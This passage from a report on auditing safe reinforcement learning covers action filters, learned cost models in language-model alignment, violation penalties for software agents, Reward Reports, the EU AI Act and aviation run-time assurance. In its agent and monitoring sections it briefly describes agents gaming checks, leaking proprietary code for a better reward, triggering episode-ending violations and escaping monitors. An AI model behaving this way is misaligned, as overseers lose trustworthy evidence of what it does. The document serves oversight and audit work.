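On the quadrotor, a higher weight led to fewer interventions and a better return. In the energy task, interventions disappeared but the return got worse. In the navigation task, the two highest weights increased the interventions they were meant to discourage. The robot's shortest path in that task runs close to obstacles, and Markgraf and colleagues report that balancing safety against performance was hard. Results varied widely between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

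### Low and high penalties against a filter

The benchmark's method of checking actions takes too much computation for systems with many state variables. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids computing the whole safe set in advance. Its method, PS2-RL, first trains a backup policy to bring the robot quickly and safely to a small region around a resting point, where a simple controller provably keeps it. Before each action, the software simulates the backup policy from the current state. A projection layer then allows only actions after which the backup policy could still bring the robot to that region in time.

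Nobody has to verify the backup network, because the guarantee holds even if the network is poor. A poor network makes the robot more cautious, since fewer states count as recoverable. The guarantee assumes a known model of how the robot moves, without random disturbances.

Yun and colleagues tested the method on tasks where following the target path exactly would break a safety limit. A wheeled robot tracks a path that swings 2.5 metres to either side, but must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre. A quadrotor tracks a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 metres, but must stay under a 3-metre ceiling. They trained each method ten times and tested each run over 1,000 episodes.

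| Method | Wheeled robot: safe episodes; sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes; position error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAC with a low penalty | 1.8%; 0.53 m | 47.3%; 1.00 m |
| SAC with a high penalty | 100%; 1.11 m | 99.9%; 1.14 m |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 30.0%; 0.52 m | 58.6%; 1.94 m |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 64.2%; 2.51 m | 70.0%; 10.62 m |
| PS2-RL | 100%; 0.53 m | 100%; 0.59 m |

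With the low penalty, the wheeled robot followed its path closely by leaving the permitted lane in almost every episode. With the high penalty, it stayed inside the lane in all 10,000 episodes, but its error was about twice as large. The quadrotor with the high penalty broke the ceiling rule in about one episode in a thousand, never by more than 4 millimetres. Counting violations on the wheeled robot would not have distinguished the high-penalty policy from the one with a proof, but the developer needed test runs to find out that the penalty was high enough.

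Both methods with cost limits were less safe than the high penalty, whereas in the CRAX benchmark a plain multiplier was safe in far more environments than a fixed penalty. The measure may explain part of this difference, because such methods control an average cost, while this test fails an episode for any violation. Yun and colleagues also ran the baselines that they compared with their own method.

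One of the other methods with formal guarantees, MPS, was safe in only 97.8% of the wheeled robot's episodes, in a set-up where the controller acts at fixed intervals. An auditor who reads "provably safe" should therefore check that the proof covers the controller as it actually runs.

### What an intervention record can show

A system that replaces or projects actions can log both the proposed and the executed action, as the drone's post-shield can. When actions are continuous, the size of each change matters as well as the number of changes, because cutting 0.41 to 0.4 and cutting 1.0 to 0.4 each count as one intervention.

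Like the drone's pre-shield, masking may leave no record of what the policy would otherwise have chosen. If the actions are discrete, the developer can save the probabilities before masking. In the earlier example, they would show that the policy gave 60% to an unsafe acceleration. An auditor should still interpret them carefully, because a policy trained with a mask never experienced the consequences of the blocked actions and so had no chance to learn that they were bad.

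The raw output of a rescaled policy is also hard to interpret. An output of 0.9 means a torque 95% of the way up the permitted range, wherever that range lies, not that the policy would have chosen a torque of 0.9 without the mask. Krasowski and colleagues report an "intervention rate" for masking, but they calculate it from the volume of the safe action set, so it can't be compared with the share of changed actions for the other two methods.

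A high rate of rejected actions doesn't prove that a task requires risk. In an illustration by Markgraf and colleagues, the best action for a quadrotor was safe, but when the filter was treated as part of the environment, the policy settled on proposing an unsafe action because of aliasing. Some of the rejected actions may also have been harmless.

If a robot's intervention rate falls from 20% to 2% over several months, the policy may have learned to propose safe actions. It may also have become overly cautious, as the energy results suggest can happen, or the robot's work may have become easier. Another possibility is that someone loosened the filter. If the upper limit on torque rises from 0.4 to 0.6, a proposal of 0.5 no longer triggers an intervention. An engineer could also lower the rate by setting the filter for weaker disturbances, such as the drone's gusts. None of the three papers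 tests whether auditors can tell these causes apart.

A good log would help with the last one, because the auditor could run the recorded states and proposed actions through the old version of the filter. If the old filter would still have changed 20% of the actions, the drop came from the new filter and not from the policy. The comparison is imperfect because a looser filter lets the robot reach states that the old one would have kept it out of. The auditor can't make this comparison at all if the developer kept only the monthly rate.

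### Removing the filter

Yun and colleagues tested whether a policy was safe without its projection layer. When they trained the quadrotor with the layer and then removed it, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 0%. They also trained a policy without the layer and added it afterwards, which kept every episode safe but made tracking 41–45% worse. The layer provided the safety in both cases, and training with it improved tracking.

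The size of the drop probably reflects the task, because the quadrotor is rewarded for following a loop that goes through the ceiling. A policy may depend much less on its filter when the safe action is also the rewarding one. In the balancing benchmark, discrete PPO with random replacement and a penalty had an intervention rate of 0.00 in testing, so it would probably have behaved much the same without the filter, though Krasowski and colleagues did not check this.

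An auditor can conclude from an episode with no interventions that the robot would have done exactly the same without the filter. By the same statistics as before, about 3,000 independent episodes without an intervention would support the claim that the filter intervenes in fewer than one episode in a thousand under the conditions tested. Once the filter has changed an action, the rest of the episode is no longer evidence about the policy alone, because the robot is in a state it might never have reached by itself.

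Gradually removing a shield as the policy becomes safe, as Kushwaha and colleagues suggest, would require this kind of evidence and then a simulator test with the filter off. A developer who intends to keep the filter should also run the simulator test, because it shows what would happen if the filter failed or a technician disabled it. A quadrotor with a policy like Yun and colleagues' should be unable to take off unless the filter is running, and it should log every attempt.

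## Language models and software agents trained with costs and violation penalties

Engineers could calculate which states of the pendulum and the quadrotor were safe, but nobody has a formula for whether a written answer is harmful. Developers who want to limit harm from a language model therefore often train a second network to score how harmful its answers are. Any limit they set then applies to those scores, which may not match the harm people care about.

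These methods build on reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model, which is the policy, then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

A single preference can hide a conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is the more helpful answer and a refusal is the safer one. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore collected two judgements:

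1. Crowdworkers check each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violations and self-harm. They label it safe only if it poses no risk in any category.
2. They rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model.
4. The language model trains for a high reward while a Lagrange multiplier, as with the patrol robot, keeps the average cost under a limit.

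Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the labels more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that often gave harmful answers, and ran the procedure three times. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added these to the training set. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. The improvement probably came partly from the new prompts and labels, not only from the cost limit.

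A separate comparison better isolates the multiplier's effect. In the first round, Dai and colleagues also trained models on the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost, using seven coefficients from 0.01 to 100. (They call this reward shaping, but here it counts as a reward penalty.) Coefficients of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Coefficients of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but these were still worse than the results with the multiplier. GPT-4 judged these comparisons. An untested coefficient between 1 and 2 might have done better.

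### What a limit on average cost allows

Dai and colleagues first required every answer to have a cost of at most 0, where a positive cost means the answer is harmful. They then relaxed this to a limit on the average cost, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason for using an average.

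This average is weaker than the one in the robot benchmarks, where costs can't fall below zero. A learned cost can be negative, which lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. Suppose 80% of answers score −5 and 20% score +15. The average is

0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 15 = −1

so the model meets a limit of 0 although one answer in five is harmful. A limit of −3 would still allow 10% of answers to score +15 if the rest score −5.

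Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0, −3 and −3 in the three rounds. They trained a new cost model for each round, so a score of −3 may not have meant the same thing in the second and third rounds. Someone could therefore relax the requirement by retraining the cost model, without changing the limit. To detect this, an auditor needs the old cost model to score the new language model's answers. Dai and colleagues trained a unified cost model on data from all three rounds to compare their language models on one scale.

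RAD, a 2026 successor described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), constrains the whole distribution of costs, not just its average. That paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. An operator could presumably change that balance without retraining, so an auditor would need a record of the setting as well as the model.

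### How a cost model can underestimate danger

A cost model usually learns from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of choices. If two answers have costs C₁ and C₂, the probability that people call the first more harmful is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(C₁ − C₂))

Equal costs give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the human choices.

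The formula depends only on differences between costs, so adding 10 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well. Dai and colleagues use the safety labels to fix the zero point. They treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer of cost 0, so a harmful answer should score above 0 and a safe one below.

A cost model can get every ranking and every label right and still give the wrong average. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* explains this with the shape of the costs. Accidents often lead to further accidents, so a few runs have very high costs, but the Bradley–Terry model tends to spread its scores symmetrically. For example, suppose a robot has a cost limit of 25 and four runs with these costs:

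| Run | True cost | Learned score (0 = limit) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | −3 |
| B | 10 | −2 |
| C | 15 | −1 |
| D | 90 | +3 |
| Average | 30 | −0.75 |

The learned scores rank the runs correctly, and only the unsafe run has a positive score. But the learned average is within the limit even though the true average exceeds it, so the robot would count as compliant during training.

The paper's remedy is a "dead zone" above the limit. An unsafe run has to score above a margin δ, not just 0. With a margin of 4, run D would need a score of 7 to count as unsafe with the same confidence as before. The learned average would then be 0.25, and training would penalise the robot.

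The researchers tested this on simulated robots whose true costs they knew. They compared a multiplier method that sees the true cost with two that learn a cost, one as in *Safe RLHF* and one with a dead zone. These are the true costs of the trained robots:

| Task (limit) | True cost given | Cost learned as in *Safe RLHF* | Cost learned with a dead zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-cheetah (5) | 4.82 | 5.58 | 4.66 |
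| Walker (5) | 4.88 | 4.91 | 4.62 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5.03 | 5.89 | 4.85 |
| Goal (20) | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push (35) | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button (40) | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

With the cost model from *Safe RLHF*, robots exceeded the cost limit on five of six tasks, by up to 35%, although they all satisfied the learned constraint. With the true cost, the average cost exceeded the limit on three tasks, by less than 4%. Most of the excess therefore came from the cost model rather than the multiplier.

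The dead zone kept the average cost within the limit on all six tasks. Of the widths tested, a width of 1 worked best, and a width of 2 made the robots too cautious. Even error-free comparisons and safety labels show only how the runs rank and whether each is within the limit, so they can't show whether run D's cost was 90 or 900. The dead zone adds an assumption about how large disasters are, and an auditor should ask for evidence to support it.

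The cost model also has to be updated as the policy changes. During training, the researchers collected new labels and adjusted the dead zone until the share of runs that the cost model classified as unsafe matched the share labelled unsafe. Without these updates, the robots' average cost exceeded the limit on both tasks tested. An auditor can make the same comparison on a finished system by having people label a new sample of its behaviour.

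The robot tests used labels with no errors, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. In *Safe RLHF*, the crowdworkers disagreed about safety a third of the time, and some of that uncertainty carried over to the cost models trained on their labels. The unified cost model classified about 86% of test answers correctly. With an error rate of about 14%, it could hardly confirm a harm rate of 2.45% by itself, so that result depends on the human labels.

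The evidence on language models is more limited. In tests on Llama-3.2-1B, another language model judged the dead-zone method's answers more harmless than a baseline's in 82.1% of comparisons, compared with 76.5% for *Safe RLHF*. The two methods had almost identical average learned costs, at −3.03 and −2.97. If the judge is right, the learned cost did not reflect a difference in safety.

### A safety test before release

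Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a pass-or-fail test to *Safe RLHF*. Their method, HC-RLHF, first sets aside some prompts. It trains a candidate on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, and then calculates an upper bound on the candidate's average cost on the prompts it set aside:

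upper bound = average cost + t × s / √m

Here m is the number of test answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the permitted probability of error. With 1,000 answers, a standard deviation of 10 and a permitted error of 10%, the added margin is about 0.41. A candidate with an average cost of −0.5 therefore passes a limit of 0, but one averaging −0.3 fails. If the candidate fails, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the original model.

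This gives an auditor a written limit, a stated level of confidence and a recorded result. But a developer whose model fails could retrain it and try again. If ten unsafe candidates each have a 10% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. The auditor should ask how many candidates the developer tested and whether each was tested on new prompts.

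In 30 trials on a small model, every candidate passed the test and was safe on a larger set of prompts. By the formula used for the robots, 30 independent successes support a failure rate below about 9.5%, just under the 10% target. The trials reused samples from the same data, so they were not fully independent. None included an unsafe candidate, so they don't show how well the test rejects one.

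A second experiment tested five stricter limits, from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while *Safe RLHF* missed the limits of −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single trial, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts and rated HC-RLHF's answer more harmless on 46 and *Safe RLHF*'s on 29, with 25 ties.

The guarantee covers the learned cost and assumes that users' prompts resemble the ones in the test. If the cost model underestimates rare disasters, averaging its scores more carefully doesn't correct the error. Chittepu and colleagues also train their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that fix the zero point in *Safe RLHF*. Lowering every cost by 10 points would fit those comparisons equally well, but many more models would then pass a limit of 0. An auditor should therefore ask how the developer decided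 which score counts as harmful.

### Limits that a program can check

The cost used to train a language model doesn't always have to be learned. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check each run for violations and limits their rate, as Roy and colleagues did with video-game characters. A limit of 0.01 allows a violation in at most 1% of runs.

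They build on GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models. For each prompt, the model generates a group of answers, and GRPO measures how far each answer's score is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. To include a cost, developers can either combine the reward and the cost into one score and then standardise it, or standardise each separately and then combine them.

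The order matters because combining the reward and cost before standardising them gives more influence to whichever varies more. Suppose the two have equal weights, but within a group the reward has a standard deviation of 2 and the cost has one of 0.3. If training combines them first, the reward has nearly seven times as much influence as the cost. An auditor who reads the weights in the training log would wrongly conclude that the two counted equally. Girgis and colleagues standardise first, so that the logged weights match the ones applied.

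The developers tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path from images. They set three requirements, each to hold in 99% of scenes. The table shows the share of real test scenes that met each requirement, and a score for progress along the route.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Right direction | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
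| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.84 |
| Fixed weights, tuned by hand | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 0.89 |
| PPO with multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.72 |
| Constrained GRPO | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.80 |

The fixed weights put 80% of the emphasis on staying on the drivable area, yet the car left it slightly more often than before. Both methods with stated limits were much better at keeping the car on the drivable area, but their cars made less progress. Constrained GRPO still missed all three targets, one of them narrowly. In harder synthetic scenes, it met them only 83% to 90% of the time.

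These results are easier to audit than an average learned cost, even though they look worse. If the agent left the drivable area in 7.2% of scenes and the limit was 1%, an auditor knows what happened and by how much it exceeded the limit. The auditor still has to check the programs that detect violations, but can do so using individual scenes.

The method was also used to train models on school mathematics problems, with a reward for short answers and a required rate of correct ones. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained with constrained GRPO got 88.7% right, compared with 76.8% for a model trained without that requirement, whose answers were about half as long. PPO with multipliers did about as well, at 89.1%. Correctness isn't a safety requirement here, but the comparison shows how training can sacrifice something important for a reward that is easier to earn.

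*SafeDojo* (2026) also standardises reward and cost separately, for robots controlled by a model that processes images and language. It estimates both from runs in a world model, which predicts the results of the robot's actions. A cost budget therefore depends on those predictions, as a limit on harmful text depends on a cost model.

### Violation penalties for software agents

A software agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as editing files or sending messages. Many rules for such agents, such as a ban on sending customer data outside the company, are simple enough for a program to check.

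Microsoft's *RL Training Governance with Violation Penalties* is a design record for Agent Lightning, its infrastructure for training agents. Microsoft was concerned that training might reward violations that help an agent finish a task, or teach it to get round its controls. The design checks the agent's actions against written rules during training, and the response depends on severity:

| Severity | Response |
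| --- | --- |
| Critical | End the episode immediately |
| High | Subtract a large amount from the reward |
| Medium | Subtract a moderate amount |
| Low | Subtract a small amount |

The system logs each violation, including low-severity ones, with the rule, a description, the severity, the step, the time and whether it blocked the action. A separate component exports training records with the name of the rule, the result of the check and whether there was a violation.

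This useful audit trail comes from the rules, the check and the log. If a developer set every penalty to zero, the system could still record the same information about each violation, because the penalty affects how the agent learns and doesn't record what the agent did.

The fields that Microsoft lists don't include the size of the penalty. Developers can change the amounts without changing the code, so the code's history may not show that a penalty was reduced. Suppose a finished task earns 15 points and someone cuts the penalty for a high-severity violation from 20 to 5. Breaking the rule to finish the task now gains 10 points instead of losing 5, but the severity in the log is still "high". The auditor needs a dated record of the penalty amounts as well as the violations.

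Microsoft states in one place that ending an episode prevents further unsafe exploration, and in another that it prevents unsafe exploration entirely. The first claim is accurate, but the second is true only if the system also blocks the critical action before it takes effect. Stopping an agent after it has deleted a database doesn't restore the data. The "blocked" field should record whether the system blocked the action before it took effect or only ended the episode afterward.

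An agent may score higher by committing a violation that ends the episode than by continuing. Suppose it loses 1 point per step and needs 30 more steps to finish a task worth 20 points. Continuing would lower its total by 10, so ending the episode is better if the violation penalty is less than 10 points. Microsoft's general rule penalizes every violation, but its list for critical violations mentions only termination. An auditor should check that the code applies both the penalty and termination.

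Microsoft lists agents learning to comply as a consequence of the design, but reports no experiment. This could be tested by training the same agent with and without the penalties, keeping the checks identical, and comparing the number of violations and finished tasks. Until someone publishes such a test, the record describes a design but is not evidence that the penalties make agents comply.

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes excluding runs that violate a rule before training compares rewards. In its example, one agent sends proprietary source code to an external tool and gets a better-looking patch. With a penalty, that run could still score higher than the others if the patch earned enough reward. Under the proposal, the run is excluded, and signed records show why. The proposal also addresses gaps that a log of violations can miss, such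 as an outdated rule or a tool whose use nobody logs. Training can't enforce a limit if the system that checks for violations never receives it.

### Training on the instrument used for the audit

Researchers often reuse the cost models that Dai and colleagues published. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses one to both train and evaluate a language model. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the unified version to supply the cost signal for training. Reuse makes experiments cheaper and easier to compare. However, a lower score from the cost model used in training is weak evidence of safety, because training directly lowers that score, even where the cost model is wrong.

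Programs that monitor an agent can also become less informative when training rewards the agent for passing their checks. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that during reinforcement learning its automated graders do not receive the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering.

An auditor should therefore keep at least one check out of training, as with the second judge used to detect reward hacking. If the developer's check finds violations in 20% of runs before training and 1% afterwards, but the auditor's check finds 20% and then 15%, the agent has mostly learned to satisfy the developer's check. The auditor should then have people examine the runs on which the two checks disagree.

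## What documentation proposals and the EU AI Act ask to see

An auditor can compare old and new cost models, penalty amounts or filters only if the developer keeps them and must hand them over. An academic proposal for documenting such systems focuses on the reward, an aviation standard focuses on the filter, and the EU AI Act touches on both.

### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers document what a system optimises and keep updating that document after deployment. The paper argues that existing formats treat a system as finished. A model card, for example, describes a trained model's intended use, performance and limitations. But developers often retrain a deployed system on data it has collected, and the system can also change its surroundings. If warehouse workers started using the aisles that a robot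 avoids, even an unchanged robot would meet people where it met none during testing, and its test results would be out of date.

Issuing a new model card after every update wouldn't be enough, according to Gilbert and colleagues, because a model card doesn't record why the designers chose a particular learning algorithm, what they expect of it, or what evidence would challenge those assumptions. A Reward Report has six sections:

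| Section | What the developer records |
| --- | --- |
| System details | Who runs the system, and when the reward is in use |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, other measures that people monitor, and known cases of reward hacking |
| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects, and how they can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | How the designers built and scaled the reward, how they measure its terms, and how they retrain |
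| Evaluation | Test results, and the required standards of performance and safety |
| System maintenance | When to revise the document, which events call for an early revision, and a changelog |

The second section separates the measures in the reward from "oversight metrics", which people watch but training doesn't use. An auditor can therefore check the agent against some measures it hasn't learned to satisfy. Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference from other kinds of documentation. Each entry gives the date of a change and the reason for it.

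### A traffic controller and its changelog

One of their worked examples is a hypothetical deployment of Project Flow, a real test platform for traffic control. The controller recommends accelerations to self-driving cars near a freeway exit in Oakland, California, to prevent stop-and-go traffic. Its reward at each step is

r = v_des − |v_des − v| − α × (sum over the cars of max(h_max − h, 0))

Here v is the speed of the traffic and v_des is the desired speed, 25 metres per second. Each car's h is its gap in seconds to the vehicle in front, and h_max is 1 second. The penalty coefficient α is 0.1. If traffic moves at 20 m/s and one car follows at 0.6 seconds, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 19.96.

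Because the formula and its values are published, anyone can apply sanity checks like those Knox and colleagues used on driving rewards. The controller loses 0.1 points per step when a car has no gap, the same as when traffic slows by 0.1 m/s. The formula has no separate term for collisions. A collision ends the simulation, so the controller loses only the reward it would have earned afterwards, which is close to nothing in a jam that won't clear. The document records that the stakeholders agreed on the parameters, but gives no reason for choosing 0.1. Its performance standard is the average state of the traffic before the controller was introduced, with no limit on collisions.

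The changelog covers eight months:

- October 2020: The developers write the first version, based on simulation only.
- January 2021: The trial starts on the real road. Caltrans, the state transport department, agrees to meet the cities of Oakland and Berkeley every six weeks.
- February: The controller performs worse than the simulation predicted, so the developers lengthen the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres and retrain.
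- April: Caltrans reports that the controller holds back diesel vehicles. The agencies start to monitor these vehicles but leave the reward alone, because accidents and drivers' complaints haven't increased.
- May: Officials note that far fewer diesel vehicles are using the exit.
- June: Residents of nearby Emeryville complain about diesel vehicles in their streets. Officials consult the changelog, trace the traffic to the problem reported in April, and set up a task force.

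The changelog helped officials find the cause, but the problem had been recorded ten weeks earlier. The new diesel metric had no threshold that required anyone to act. The document also gives conflicting dates for when the problem first appeared in the changelog, February in one section and April in another, so an auditor who needs exact dates should compare a Reward Report with the code's version history. The whole deployment is hypothetical, so it illustrates the format but does not show that the format works.

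### Whether anyone uses them

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), an earlier policy paper, gives the long-term goal as certification for each domain where reinforcement learning is deployed, with regulators also expected to use the documents for continuous monitoring. Neither seems to have happened. The Reward Reports website lists no company or agency that has adopted the format. Its organisers planned a conference workshop where participants could try out and criticise the template, and Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* introduces it to students, but neither is an example of its use in deployment.

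A report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, is the closest thing to a real case. Gilbert and colleagues compiled it from published material and correspondence with the chatbot's designers, so, like any outsiders, they could fill in the template only with what the developer disclosed. They left the entries on measurement and engineering tricks blank, and noted that Meta had not made public how often it would retrain the model.

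### Documentation, logs and human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act can compel a developer to provide such information, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, for example in employment or education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

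One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies access to the necessary standards and guidelines first. The European Commission had proposed making the dates depend on whether these were ready, but the final text sets fixed dates, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. For regulated products, the AI requirements become part of the existing conformity assessment. Whether a warehouse robot is high-risk depends on how EU product law treats the machine. The rest of this example assumes that the robot is high-risk.

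Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain. The item most relevant to reinforcement learning is a description of what the system is designed to optimise for and the relevance of its different parameters. The Annex doesn't mention rewards, cost limits or shields, and the Act doesn't require any particular training method. But a provider probably couldn't describe what a trained policy is designed to optimise for without describing its reward, and its cost limit if it has one.

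Annex IV also covers the main design choices and the reasons for them, the test procedures, and dated and signed test reports. The provider has to describe relevant changes over the system's lifetime, including any it planned in advance. A shield that grows while in use, like the one Heck and colleagues built for a drone, would presumably count as a planned change.

Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify when the system may present a risk or may have changed substantially, and it must support monitoring after the sale. If a filter stops the robot in front of a person, that stop is an obvious event to log. The same requirement applies to a robot without a filter, but its developer has to add a way to detect contacts and near misses.

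Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them during use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, avoid relying on it too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state. An automatic filter doesn't meet this requirement by itself, because no person takes part in its decisions. It could even block a person's override, just as the water-tank shield can keep the valve open after the controller sends a command to close it. An auditor should press the robot's stop button when the filter would block stopping, and see which command the robot carries out.

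None of these three articles sets a number such as one contact per thousand trips. The provider has to choose the level and justify it.

Gilbert and colleagues objected that governance frameworks, including the draft of the Act, often assume a system that doesn't change. The Act's duties to update documentation and describe changes partly answer that objection. *TechOps* (2025) finds that neither model cards nor existing system-level documents fully cover the Act's documentation requirements, and offers separate templates for data, models and applications. A Reward Report would supply much of the material on optimisation and changes, but its template doesn't require a log of individual actions.

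### A trusted monitor around an untrusted controller

Aviation engineers have a standard for software that they can't verify by the usual methods. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, describes run-time assurance, in which simpler, trusted components watch a complex controller and take over when necessary. ASTM is a standards organisation, and it wrote this practice mainly for unmanned aircraft. The complex controller can be a neural network or anything else that its developers did not build to accepted aerospace practices. Four components surround it:

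- The input manager checks incoming data. It would reject a compass reading of 400 degrees, for instance.
- The safety monitor watches the controller's output, the aircraft's behaviour, or both.
- The recovery function supplies a safe alternative, such as a climb away from the ground.
- The switch passes on either the complex controller's commands or the recovery function's, as the monitor directs.

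All four must be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that their developers worked with acceptable rigour. A safety assessment determines how much rigour each one needs. The complex controller does not need this evidence. Compliance with the standard is not certification by an aviation authority. When ASTM wrote the practice, it noted that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such controllers.

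One of its examples is the system that keeps US Air Force F-16s from flying into the ground. The untrusted controller is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The monitor leaves the pilot in control until a crash is imminent. An autopilot then pulls the aircraft away and returns control to the pilot.

The designer has to define an outer boundary that the system must never cross, and an inner one that triggers the recovery function while there is still enough room for it to work. Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 2 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s². It covers 0.4 metres before braking and 1 metre while braking, so a trigger distance of 1.5 metres is just enough for a person standing still. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, they cover another 1.8 metres in the 1.2 seconds it takes to stop, so the trigger distance has to be at least 3.2 metres.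 The standard requires designers to work out such delays from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.

They must also calculate the system's coverage, the set of conditions in which it can keep its promise:

coverage = (conditions some monitor can handle) ∩ (conditions some recovery function can handle)

If the robot's monitor detects people only in lit aisles and its brakes work as specified only on dry floors, the system's coverage is limited to aisles that are both lit and dry. The designer must ensure nobody relies on the system anywhere else. An auditor can compare the stated coverage with the building.

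The standard also recommends against using run-time assurance to compensate for a poorly designed complex controller, but it does not require this. None of its numbered requirements is to log when the monitor takes over, so a developer could comply with F3269 and still have no intervention record to show under Article 12.

### An evidence file for the warehouse robot

Suppose an auditor is reviewing three versions of the warehouse robot. The first was trained with a penalty for touching people, the second was trained under a limit of one contact per thousand trips, and the third has a filter that allows only stopping or reversing when a person is less than 1.5 metres ahead. The auditor asks each developer for the same things.

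| Evidence | Reward penalty | Cost limit | Filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the robot optimises | Reward code, penalty coefficient and reasons for its value | Reward code, definition of cost and the limit | Reward code for the policy behind the filter |
| Required level of safety | A separate document, if one exists | One contact per thousand trips | The 1.5-metre rule and the conditions it covers |
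| Tests before release | Contacts in about 3,000 independent trips | The same trips, compared with the limit | The same trips, plus tests of the sensors, brakes and fallback |
| Record of operation | Contacts and near misses from added sensors | The same | Proposed and executed actions, measured distance and filter version |
| History of changes | Old reward code and coefficients, with dates | Old limits and cost functions, with dates | Old specifications, models and sensor software, with dates |
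| Human oversight | Test of the stop button | Test of the stop button | Test of the stop button with the filter active |

The filter's file is the longest because it has to cover both the filter and the policy. Its history also has to include changes outside the software. If the customer loads heavier bins and the robot's braking drops to 1 m/s², the robot needs 2.4 metres to stop, even for someone standing still. The 1.5-metre rule would no longer prevent contact, even though its wording hadn't changed.

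### The same filter around two different rewards

The reward still matters once a tested filter is in place, because the filter specifies only what the robot may not do, and a robot can do a great deal of harm or annoyance within those limits. A developer might argue that the reward is irrelevant, which is reasonable for the hazards that the filter covers. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) similarly says that the learned component "may still contain surprises" but that the architecture keeps them from affecting safety.

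Two robots have the same filter, and both earn 10 points for delivering a bin, with a discount factor of 0.99. The second loses 2 points if it follows a worker closely, while the first has no penalty for crowding people. If a worker is walking slowly ahead, a robot that hangs back delivers the bin at step 30, for a return of about 7.4. A robot that closes in until the worker steps aside delivers it at step 22, for a return of about 8.0 before any penalty.

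The first robot therefore does best by crowding the worker. If the second robot would lose its 2 points at step 10, crowding would earn it only about 6.2, so it does best by hanging back. The filter never intervenes as long as the first robot stays 1.6 metres behind. Both robots have a perfect safety record and an empty intervention log, even though the first follows people closely down the aisles all day.

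A good observer might notice this in a test, but an auditor who has read the two rewards knows to look for it. Reading the rewards also helps the auditor predict what happens if the filter fails. Neither reward penalizes touching someone, so both policies may depend on the filter to prevent it, just as Yun and colleagues' quadrotor depended on its filter.

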